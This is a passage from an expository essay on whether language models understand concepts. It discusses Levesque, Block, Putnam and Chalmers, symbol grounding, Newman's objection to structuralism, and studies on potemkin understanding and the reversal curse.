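| All twenty numbers at once (Book A) | 10²⁰⁰ | None |

Further books could fill the space before the last row without leaving a gap, such as one with a table of 10³⁰ entries for adding three whole numbers at a time. Levesque thinks that someone who looked up whole ten-digit numbers and carried the extra digits would be adding in base 10¹⁰. In his view, these methods differ from Book A because they are general. One more page would adapt Book B to lists of any length, with numbers of any size, but no added page would do that for Book A. The series therefore has a threshold between methods that are general and those that are not.

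Levesque concludes that nobody could produce these sums without actually adding. He then argues that faking an unrestricted conversation in Chinese is even less plausible, since conversation is much more complicated. He and Block disagree less than they seem to, because Block uses his imaginary machine to refute a claim about what intelligence is, while Levesque is arguing about what behaviour is good evidence for. If a physically possible machine gives correct answers for far more inputs than it could store, it must exploit some regularity that connects the inputs, so part of the complex-program reply still holds for such machines.

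### What a limit on size leaves out

A limit on size shows that some computation takes place, but whether it is the right computation depends on the task. Addition is an exact task, so Levesque can argue that the computation is the right one. He argues that if nobody can look up the answers, the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results, and that people would call any such procedure addition if it worked for every list of numbers. Even a strange procedure would count. For example, the method for multiplying long numbers that Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published in 1962 needs far fewer steps than the one children learn, but it is still multiplication.

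Even so, the person with Book B may understand very little about addition. Levesque grants that he need not know that he is adding, or even that the marks are numbers. Levesque compares him to a man who speaks French without knowing that it is a friend's first language, and so does not know that he can speak his friend's first language. The person in the room likewise knows how to add, but he could not use this skill to count apples, and Book B does not include the fact that subtraction undoes addition. According to the relational claim, he therefore lacks most of the concept. The size limit guarantees only the structure that the task requires. A defender of the complex-program reply can answer by broadening the task to include counting, subtracting and explaining the results, each of which would require more links.

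The step from addition to conversation is the weakest part of Levesque's argument, and he admits that he can describe only loosely what a book for Chinese would contain. Unlike a list of twenty numbers, which has one correct sum, most remarks have many acceptable replies. People also tend to say the same things, so a table that covered a tiny fraction of possible remarks might help quite often, whereas one that covered a tiny fraction of possible lists would almost never help.

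People also misread questions, lose interest and ramble, so Block suggests that a machine which only had to do as well as most people might combine a fairly small table with tricks from ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist. ELIZA looked for keywords and ranked them. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked out "father" and replied "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It was small and computed its replies, but it had no link from "father" to "parent" or "man". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private, but it rarely fooled people for long if they were trying to test it.

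A language model with billions of weights is far too small to be Block's table, but it may still combine memorised passages with general structure. Levesque's argument makes pure retrieval very unlikely for a model that converses well on unfamiliar subjects, but we can't work out from it how much the model relies on each.

### Whether a rock runs every program

Searle also argued, in 1990, that under the right interpretation his wall was running WordStar, a word processor of the time. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) sets out and criticises a more detailed argument that Hilary Putnam had published in 1988. Putnam argued that every ordinary object runs every program, so running the right program cannot be what gives something a mind. If Putnam is right, any complex system contains whatever relational structure a person looks for in it.

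Putnam's argument concerns *finite-state automata*, abstract machines with a list of states and rules for which state comes next. His example is an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. He compares it to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from the rock's surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam groups the rock's states from the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes as A, and those from the other three minutes as B. Under this description, the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. With different groupings, the same seven minutes could match any other automaton of this simple kind.

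A rock does not answer questions, so Putnam makes a more limited claim about automata with inputs and outputs. He argues that any system with the right inputs and outputs runs every program that would produce them. If he is right, Block's table would run the same program as an intelligent machine that gives the same replies, and the difference in processing Block described would disappear.

Chalmers answers that Putnam has matched the automaton's states on one occasion but not its structure. In a real automaton, state A leads to state B however the machine got into A. If the rock's surroundings had been slightly different at 12:03, it might have moved into a state that belongs to neither group. An automaton may also have a rule that C leads to D, even if it never enters C on a particular run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to that rule. Chalmers makes the same point about a videotape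 of his life. The tape could go through the same sequence of states as he did, but if events had gone differently, he would have responded differently and the tape would not.

He then finds that this answer is not quite enough. An object satisfies all the conditions for implementing any automaton without inputs if it contains a clock, which moves reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Adding a record of past inputs extends this to automata with inputs, so long as the object gives the right outputs. This has an odd consequence for a program that receives a number, laboriously works out whether it is prime and then outputs zero either way. A device that simply outputs zero every time would count as running this program, provided it also had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

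Chalmers blames the fact that these automata represent a machine's whole state as a single unit. He proposes automata whose states have many components, each of which must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. The next value of each component can depend on the current values of the others, and the rules must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur. A rock has almost no chance of satisfying these conditions by accident. A contrived system could still satisfy them if every component kept a record of the whole system's past. With three components, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer after a hundred steps. Such a system is logically possible but, again, too large to exist physically. Chalmers thinks such systems have the wrong causal structure and should not count whatever their size, but he does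 not settle exactly what condition would exclude them.

Chalmers's account also gives the systems reply a firmer basis. In the Chinese Room, the marks on paper affect one another according to the program's rules, and different questions would have led them to interact differently. This causal structure is separate from the one in the man's brain, although he moves the marks. Chalmers expects a second mind to go with it. This depends on the further assumption that the right causal structure is enough for a mind, and he acknowledges that defending this assumption is the harder half of the task.

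Some philosophers doubt that unused possibilities can matter so much. Tim Maudlin, whose objection Chalmers mentions, asks whether blocking an idle connection in the brain could change what someone is experiencing at that moment. Seemingly it could not, although it would change what the brain would have done in other circumstances. Bishop's *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) makes a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system reproduces the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. These are serious difficulties for the view that consciousness consists in running a program, but they matter less for concepts. A conceptual role, as Block defines it, includes what a thought would have led to in other circumstances, so a system that merely reproduced one sequence of states would not have one.

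### Explicit, implicit and merely ascribed structure

Levesque's two books make it easier to say what a program "contains". Some of the structure in Book B, such as the instruction to carry a digit, is *explicit*, because the book states it and the person reads it. Other structure is *implicit* in the rules. Book B doesn't state that the order of the numbers makes no difference to their sum, but a person who follows the instructions will get the same answer in any order. Likewise, the fact that bachelors have no wives is implicit in a program that can derive it from its definitions.

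An implicit relation may be at least as useful as an explicit stored definition, since it may affect thousands of answers. The complex-program reply is most convincing as a claim about implicit structure, because its defenders then do not need to find a sentence about wives in the program.

The order of the numbers makes no difference in Book A either, because the printer has put the same sum in every entry that needs it. But these entries don't depend on one another. If one is wrong, one list out of 10²⁰⁰ gets the wrong answer, and the same numbers in a different order still get the right one. Book B's answers do depend on one another, through the entries and rules they share. Suppose its table gives 13 for 7 and 5. To add twenty ten-digit numbers, the person must add 200 digits one at a time, with about a one in a hundred chance of using that entry each time. About 87% of random lists will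 come out wrong, since 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

Any careful reader could discover the pattern in Book A because it is in the book, whereas the program in Putnam's rock exists only in an observer's description. *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn*, a forum post, illustrates this with a list of whole numbers. Someone can match 1 to the first step of any computation, 2 to the second and so on, and then claim that the list performs the computation. But the matching only lists the steps, and whoever writes it down must get them from somewhere else. Similarly, anyone who wanted to use the rock to find out what follows from "Felix is a cat" would first have to work out the answer, and then label the rock's next state "Felix is an animal".

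## Whether relations among concepts are enough without a link to the world

A program can infer "has no wife" from "bachelor" without any connection to actual bachelors. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could mean anything if they were connected only to other symbols, and called this the *symbol grounding problem*. His example was a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. She could look up every word without learning which one refers to horses.

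Harnad's grounding problem is a stronger objection to the complex-program reply than to the relational claim. If understanding also requires grounding, a program without it could contain every relation among concepts and still differ in kind from a person who understands them.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, apply the problem to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a *communicative intent*, which is what someone uses the expression to achieve. Understanding an expression means recovering i from e. The intent usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened. They conclude that a system trained only on text can't learn the pairs, however much text it receives, because text contains the expressions but not the intents.

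Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot follow them, because it has never connected the words "coconut" and "rope" with objects. It still passes for B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no useful answer. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

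The prediction that such a system would have no useful advice now looks wrong, since current models can give sensible advice about bears. They are an imperfect counterexample, because most have had training beyond predicting text, and people have written far more about bears than two islanders would. Good advice could not refute Bender and Koller's more basic claim that the octopus's words would not be about coconuts even if its advice were good.

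They also imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without showing it what the programs do, and then asking it to run one. They admit that the test is unfair because the training data lack the necessary information. But they concede that real code includes *unit tests*, which state what output a piece of code should give for a certain input, and that these provide partial grounding, though a developer would have to equip the learner to recognise them. However, a network that predicts text must also predict the outputs stated in the tests, so it might discover the connection between code and output without help. Text can therefore carry some information about what lies outside it, though how much remains an open question.

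### Newman's objection

A defender of relations can say that the islanders' messages are structured like the islands. If "coconut" relates to other words roughly as coconuts relate to other things, perhaps the resemblance makes the word about coconuts. The best objection to this comes from a reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in 1927 that we know only the structure of the parts of the world we do not perceive. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, replied that this would be almost nothing to know.

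Newman defines two systems as having the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first stand in a relation R exactly when their partners stand in a relation S. For example, suppose someone draws a dot for each person in a group and joins the dots of people who know each other. The drawing has the same structure as the group, even though being joined by a line does not resemble knowing someone.

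Some structures allow more than one pairing. In rock, paper, scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Suppose a traveller hears of a foreign game in which *ka* beats *lo*, *lo* beats *mi* and *mi* beats *ka*. Both games are cycles, so she can match *ka* with rock, scissors or paper, and each choice fixes the other two signs. All three matches preserve the structure equally well.

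A chain, by contrast, is asymmetric, because its top, middle and bottom members cannot take each other's places. A gold medal ranks just above silver, and silver just above bronze. If the traveller learns that *pu* ranks just above *ra*, and *ra* just above *ti*, then *pu* can match only gold, *ra* only silver and *ti* only bronze.

Once she knows that the words are about medals, she can use asymmetry to work out which word goes with which medal, but asymmetry alone doesn't show that they are about medals. On a shopping list, bread may come just above milk, and milk just above eggs, and this chain matches *pu*, *ra* and *ti* just as well. Newman's theorem generalizes this. For any set of objects and any structure that their number allows, there is a relation among the objects with that structure. Russell had defined a relation as, in effect, a set of pairs, so anyone can produce the required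 relation by listing the right pairs.

| | Cycle of three | Chain of three |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to match one to another of the same kind | 3 | 1 |
| Different ones that can be defined on the same three objects | 2 | 6 |
| Ways to match one to three objects if any relation among them will do | 6 | 6 |

The last row is the product of the other two, and equals the number of ways to pair three things with three others. The chain has fewer matches than the cycle only if something has already fixed the relation among the objects. Otherwise, the chain has as many matches as the cycle, despite its asymmetry. According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, the consequence for Russell is that the number of things in the world would be the only fact about it left to discover by observation.

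Excluding "fictitious" relations, which are only lists of pairs, would not exclude all trivial ones. Newman imagines four objects already named a, α, β and γ. The relation "denoted by letters of different alphabets" holds between a and each of the others, but between no other pair. It is more than a list, yet it is trivial, and we cannot tell trivial relations from important ones if we know only which objects they connect. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* suggests preferring whichever structure came first, since others may depend on it. This would exclude the alphabet relation, because the names came from an earlier structure, but not the shopping list, whose order does not depend on anyone having ranked medals.

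Newman still thought that structure was informative about a definite relation that we already know, and that Russell therefore had to allow direct knowledge of at least one such relation, such as one event happening next to another. Anyone who argues that relations among concepts are enough needs something similar for concepts.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that the objection does not apply to language models, because the relation among their vectors is fixed. Researchers measure the cosine between the vectors and do not invent a relation to suit the result. This answers half of the objection. If researchers also fix a relation among things, such as how similar two colours look to people, then a match is a discovery, because it could have failed to appear. But the researchers chose colours, and the vectors may match other relations equally well. The match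 alone does not determine which of these relations the model's states are about.

### Matching conceptual systems by their relations

Real conceptual systems are much larger than a set of medals, which makes them easier to match. Ten concepts can pair with ten others in 3,628,800 ways, but each set also has 45 pairwise similarities, and most wrong pairings will mismatch many of these.

Robert Goldstone and Brian Rogosky tested the idea in 2002 with ABSURDIST, a program that received only the similarities among concepts within each of two systems. Possible pairings of concepts across the systems strengthened one another if they preserved those similarities and weakened one another if they conflicted. In simulations, the program could find the correct pairings from the similarities alone, and a little outside information about which concepts corresponded helped it considerably. Brett Roads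 and Bradley Love (2020), in *Learning as the unsupervised alignment of conceptual systems*, compared systems derived from text with systems derived from images. They argued that each concept has a distinctive pattern of similarities that recurs across systems, and found that matching became easier as the number of concepts grew.

In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues did something similar with *embeddings*, the vectors that models produce for whole pieces of text. They trained a translator to convert one model's embeddings into another's without showing it both models' vectors for the same text. The translated vectors were close to those the second model would have produced.

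Søgaard cites this work along with earlier programs that built bilingual dictionaries without example translations. He argues that such dictionaries would have been impossible if models had learned only how words relate to one another, so the models must have learned something about what words refer to. The first step is doubtful because ABSURDIST matched concepts using only internal relations, so we should expect matching to succeed if two systems share a rich enough structure. Bender and Koller had already considered that models might translate accurately after seeing only separate texts in each language. They preferred to conclude that translation does not require understanding.

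The results do weaken another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model learns from English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They say the model could not answer how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because its training contained no information about what words refer to. But if the similarities among words resemble the similarities among images, the text and photographs together do contain some of this information, and a learner with both might be able to use it. The octopus has only the messages, so it has nothing to match them with until someone supplies a second system.

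Søgaard makes a related concession. He distinguishes *weak* reference, which connects words with some representation of the world, such as images or recordings of brain activity, from *strong* reference, which connects words with the world itself. He claims empirical support only for weak reference.

### What text alone recovers

Text seems to preserve more of the world's structure for some subjects than for others. Abdou and colleagues (2021) gave three language models colour words such as "violet", "turquoise" and "olive", and found a modest but statistically significant match between the resulting activations and a standard three-dimensional map of colours. The models had received no visual input, but words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, presumably because people write about similar colours in similar ways.

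Qihui Xu and colleagues published a much broader comparison in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They asked language models to rate several thousand words and compared the results with ratings people had given for the same features. Some features were not directly connected to the senses or movement, such as how emotionally arousing a word is. Others concerned how strongly people experience something through a particular sense, such as smell, or through action with a part of the body, such as the hand or foot. The models agreed best with people on the first kind, less well on the sensory features, and least on those involving movement. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on features related to vision.

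We would expect this pattern if text conveys some relations much better than others, and the improvement from images suggests that part of the shortfall comes from missing experience. But the results don't measure grounding directly. A model could learn from text that people smell roses and hold hammers, and reproduce the ratings without any connection to roses or hammers. It could also encode information about movement in its activations but fail to use it when asked for a number. The study is stronger evidence about which relations models recover than about whether those relations are enough.

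### Whether the system exploits the correspondence

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts that structural correspondences are too common to make anything a representation by themselves. He argues that a correspondence can do so only if the system *exploits* it, meaning that the correspondence helps explain why the system succeeds at its tasks.

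The standard example is a rat's sense of place. Certain cells in the rat's brain, called place cells, are active when it is in particular locations. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the connections among the cells correspond to the layout of the rat's surroundings. Some models of how rats plan routes propose that the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal. If these models are right, a rat whose cells matched the layout less well would choose worse routes. The correspondence would then help the rat find its way, which a shopping list does not do for the traveller.

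Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides exploitation into two conditions. First, the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relations. If a person's neurons differed slightly in colour, and the differences happened to match something in her surroundings, the colours would still represent nothing, because nothing in the brain responds to them. Second, the system's success must depend on the match with the outside structure. Distances among patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances among asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to those internal distances, their match with the asteroids does not explain how the frog catches flies.

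The second condition is harder for a language model to meet because it depends on what counts as success. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

He proposes to settle such cases by looking at what training rewarded. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting a false sentence if the text contains it. When developers then train the model on human ratings of how helpful and honest its answers are, an answer can be rated highly because it is true, so telling the truth becomes part of the model's task. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière reach a similar conclusion in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), and they too deny that structural correspondence is enough without use. But human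 raters can reward only what they believe to be true, and they too may not have heard about Kraków.

We cannot tell from a model's training task alone which correspondence it exploits. A model trained only to predict text might represent real geography because doing so improves its predictions. Or it might rely on which city names tend to occur near which country names, and correspond to real geography only because the text does. Williams suggests an experiment to distinguish these possibilities. "Sydney" may occur with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, so the pattern linking countries to their capitals differs from the pattern linking them to their most mentioned cities. Researchers could shift a model's activations towards one pattern or the other and see which change improves its performance more.

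Nobody has yet run exactly this test. Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) came close when they moved two models' activations for city names away from the values that matched the cities' true coordinates. The models became much worse at identifying which country a city was in. Williams has reservations because the researchers scored answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to predict text, and because they did not compare geography with patterns of word use.

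Søgaard is more confident that models already exploit correspondences with the world. He cites several studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched the structure of other languages or databases of facts. But the statistics of text also resemble those facts, so a model that relied only on text would probably show the same trend.

Søgaard also objects to making content depend on training history. Suppose a model is so good that training on human feedback changes none of its weights, so the models before and after that training are identical. On Mollo and Millière's view, as he reads it, only the words of the model with the extra training refer to anything. If people copy both models, some copies will understand language while other, identical copies will not. Søgaard finds this absurd, but such a difference is more plausible for some properties than for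 others. A perfect forgery of a banknote is identical to a real one and still isn't money, because of where it came from. What a word refers to may also depend on origin, but whether something has an ability does not, so anyone who thinks that understanding is an ability should be reluctant to say that one copy has it and the other does not.

### Reference borrowed from other speakers

People often refer to things they have never encountered. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models can do the same. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, adapt one of Mandelkern and Linzen's examples. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so her claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even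 though she knows nothing true about him. When she uses the name, it refers to him because she got it from people who used it for him.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text used to train a model consists of words with this kind of history, and that this answers Bender and Koller's objection that the model receives only form. The argument seriously challenges the idea that reference requires seeing or touching anything, but it has little to do with relational structure. Lucy's word "Peano" refers to Peano, but she connects it to almost nothing else, so she understands almost nothing about who he was. If the argument works, a model could likewise have grounding without much understanding.

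Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a reference requires an intention to use the word as others do. They take this point from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would no longer be referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that this intention may be very slight, and they see no clear argument that models lack it.

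### The case that outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing determines the meaning of any word a language model produces, because the model has no intentions about what its words mean. Suppose that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is in fact a baseball bat, and everyone around her assumes she means a baseball bat. Most people would still judge that she has said something false, which suggests that her own intention determined what "bat" meant. On their view, readers supply an *ersatz* meaning for a model's words, as they would if an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like an English sentence.

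For them, it is enough that an internal representation of the right kind explains what a speaker says, even if she couldn't put her intentions into words. Much therefore depends on what is inside a model, but they wrongly assume that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether it refers to the animal or to the sports equipment. In a transformer, this is true only of the vector that enters the first layer, since later layers draw on the surrounding words.

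A model that separates the two uses of "bat" may still represent only two patterns of words. To show this, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that the people who wrote the training text spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, the model would learn the same weights and produce the same sentences, so its output cannot depend on what the words mean.

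But keeping the statistics the same is not easy. If "coconut" meant nail and nothing else changed, people would write about hammering coconuts into planks. English* would have to change the meanings of many words together while preserving the whole pattern of their use. Newman's theorem guarantees that some such reinterpretation exists if a word can stand for any relation at all. Anyone who rejects shopping lists and alphabets as candidates for what people talk about has a reason to doubt that people could speak English*.

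Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise the same problem for conceptual role semantics in its most favourable case, the word "and". They grant that a model may follow the logical rules for "and". A table can summarise these rules by giving 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. An electrical switch can satisfy the same table, with high voltage for 1 and low voltage for 0, without meaning anything. The table describes "and" if 1 stands for true, but it describes "or" if 1 stands for false, because a sentence with "or" is false only when both of its parts are false. Something outside the table, such as which sentences a speaker asserts and which she denies, has to determine what 1 stands for.

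### Five positions and a sixth

Søgaard sorts the published views into five positions, based on whether their proponents think a model's words have inferential relations to one another and whether they think those words also refer to things.

| Position | Inferential relations | Reference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No | Bender and Koller |
| Relations only | Yes | No | Piantadosi and Hill |
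| Structural match | Yes | Yes, because the model's structure resembles the world's | Søgaard's earlier work |
| Shared language | Yes | Yes, because the words come from people who used them to refer | Mandelkern and Linzen |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only after training on human feedback | Mollo and Millière |

He thinks the disagreement between the first two positions may be largely about how to use the word "meaning". Models generalise to text they have not seen, so they cannot have memorised all their inferences. He suspects that Bender and Koller would accept this and deny only that such inferences count as meaning.

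He argues against relying on a shared language alone by imagining two models that learn from the same text, in which the sentence "Benny slams the door" appears once. Both can complete "Benny slams the", but one has associated "door" with slamming and the other with Benny. Their words have the same history, yet the first model seems to understand the sentence better. This is a good argument that understanding depends on more than history, but Mandelkern and Linzen could accept it, since they were explaining only reference.

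Søgaard prefers a sixth position, on which a model's words can refer both through structure and through their history. He suggests that colour words depend more on structure and proper names more on history. This fits the examples of "violet" and "Peano" well. "Violet" has a definite place among the other colours, but if Peano had been called something else, the relations between his name and other words would hardly have to change. If Søgaard is right, a model's use of some words may be better grounded than its use of others, so grounding is not a single ingredient that a system has or lacks.

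## Behavioural tests of whether models can use what they define

Researchers can ask a model to define a word and then check whether it uses the word as the definition requires, whether or not the model's words refer to anything. A system that has only a stored definition should define the word correctly but fail to use it correctly. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven models in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*.

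They began with a question about exams. A teacher can ask only a few of the possible questions about haikus, but we usually trust the result, because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku, so a single question can expose it. Mancoridis and colleagues call a set of questions a *keystone* if nobody who misunderstands the concept could answer all of them correctly. They represent a person's interpretation of a concept as a function f, which gives 1 for each text that the person accepts as valid and 0 for each text that she rejects. The correct interpretation is f*, and F is the set of interpretations that people actually have. A keystone is a smallest set of texts S for which

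if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

If a model's interpretation lies outside F, the model could answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages. If models are capable of it, an exam that is valid for people may not be valid for models.

### Defining, classifying, generating and editing

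The researchers chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques (such as the haiku), 9 concepts from game theory (such as the zero-sum game), and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). They used the definition of each concept as its keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly in 211 of 224 attempts (94.2%).

The models then had to use the concepts. In the classification task, they labelled examples as instances or non-instances of the concept. In the generation task, they wrote an instance that met extra conditions, such as being about friendship and including the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one, such as by completing a haiku with a missing part.

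The *potemkin rate* is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, counting only concepts it had defined correctly. Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers for that task. A rate of 1 then means the model did no better than chance. They did not double the rates for the other two tasks, where a guess would rarely succeed.

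| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| All seven | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The overall classification rate of 0.55 means about 27.5% of the answers were wrong, a smaller share than in the other two tasks. Small differences between models mean little, especially in the generation task, where each model wrote only one answer per concept.

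One of the failures concerns the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. GPT-4o explained the scheme correctly, but when the researchers asked it to write in the scheme, it chose words that did not rhyme. When they asked it about the result, it seemed to recognise the mistake. Language models receive tokens rather than sounds, which may make rhyming harder, but GPT-4o evidently had enough information about these words to identify the problem afterwards.

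A model that had only stored definitions and guessed at every classification would have a classification rate of 1. All seven models did considerably better. Their scores are consistent with knowing the answer 45% of the time and guessing the rest, since 45% plus half of the remaining 55% is 72.5%. The models could therefore use the concepts they defined, but not reliably.

The gap between defining a concept and using it also varied by subject and task. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified only 9% of the game-theory examples but 41% of those about psychological biases. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified 82% of the game-theory examples correctly but failed every generation task in that subject, a difference that a single score for understanding game theory would hide.

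All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates don't indicate how often models from late 2026 would fail the same tasks.

### Whether models contradict themselves

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but mistaken interpretation of it, like a person who always gives haikus an extra syllable, or it may have no stable interpretation. To find out, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own examples and asked whether each was an instance of the concept. They doubled the share of contradictory answers so that a score of 1 again means chance.

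The overall score was 0.22, which means the models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and OpenAI's o3-mini only 0.03. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, although it had failed many of the other tasks. Its answers mostly agreed with one another but often disagreed with the researchers' labels.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models have conflicting representations of the same concept. That may go too far, because producing something and recognising it are different skills. A person who cannot draw a horse can usually see that her drawing does not look like one, but we would not say that she has two conflicting concepts of a horse. GPT-4o could have failed at its verse in the same way. The model still lacked part of the conceptual role of rhyme, which includes what someone can do with the concept.

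The researchers also devised an automatic test that needs no expert labels. A model that has answered an exam question correctly writes five more questions about the same concept, answers them and then grades its own answers. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers had each model write a subtly wrong version of each answer and grade that too. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31% of the time, which doubles to a potemkin rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because rejecting a correct answer also shows a misunderstanding of the concept, and the test misses any mistake that the model accepts in its own answers.

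One of their examples makes the argument look weaker. Claude correctly answered a question about second cousins and then wrote a new one: what is your relationship to someone whose father's grandfather was the brother of your mother's grandfather? It answered "third cousins" but failed to endorse that answer when grading it. The answer was right, because the children of two brothers are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins and their great-grandchildren are third cousins. Claude's grading error does count as a mistake about cousins, but if a person lost track of a generation in a family tree, we would probably call it a slip and not a misunderstanding of what a cousin is.

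### Whether a person would pass

Under the formal definition of a keystone, a person or model has misinterpreted a concept if f differs from f* for even one text, including through a slip. By that standard, someone who once miscounts the syllables in a long word does not understand haikus.

A more serious problem with using definitions as keystones is that a student can memorise the definition of Pareto optimality (an outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse) and still be unable to apply it. The relational claim itself assumes that someone could recite a definition without understanding it. If such people exist, a definition is not a keystone for people either, and a model that defines a concept but misapplies it may be failing in the same way they do.

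Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that a model might only have memorised a definition. They accept that a teacher might not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times, so they repeated part of the analysis with a stricter keystone that required a correct definition and several correct classifications. The models that passed did only slightly better on ten further questions about the same concept. This is a good answer to the objection, though it covers only the classification task.

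The researchers did not give the tasks to a comparison group of people. They say that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, and support this with examples they selected. But some of the tasks look hard. One is to construct a game with three actions for each player in which all the numbers are different and there are exactly a given number of Pareto optimal outcomes, such as four. Another is to construct a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first action with a given probability, such as 0.3. Many people who can define these concepts would need several attempts.

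The examples of psychological biases raise a different difficulty, because the correct answers depended on judgement. The researchers took posts from an internet forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each poster showed a particular bias. The majority view counted as correct, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with a dissenting psychologist. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the majority about 31% of the time, but made no mistakes when it had to write examples of the biases or add a line to a post that introduced or removed one. It is hard to believe that it understood the biases well enough for those tasks but not well enough to recognise them, so some of the disagreement may be about how to interpret the posts.

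Even so, a model's correct definition of a concept does not establish that the model understands it. Evidence from psychology also supports this conclusion. In the Sally-Anne test, a child has to predict where Sally will look for an object that Anne moved while Sally was away. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), models that pass tests like this can fail when researchers subtly rephrase or translate the story. Researchers do not need to compare models with people to show that a model can define a concept correctly and fail to use it, though they would need that comparison to show that models misunderstand concepts in ways that people never do.

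### The reversal curse

Models can also fail to use stored information other than definitions. If Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*, then the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that the language models of the time did not make even this simple inference.

They invented facts like this one so that no model could have read them before. They then *fine-tuned* GPT-3 on these facts, that is, trained it further on a small set of texts. In one group of 30 facts the name always came first, and in another the description did. The model saw 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order. The researchers then asked it questions in both directions.

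| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When a question reversed the order of a sentence GPT-3 had been trained on, the model gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one. For example, the researchers trained it on text that named the composer before *Abyssal Melodies*, then asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Larger models did no better. Including other facts in both orders did not help either, although the model might have learned from them that such sentences are reversible.

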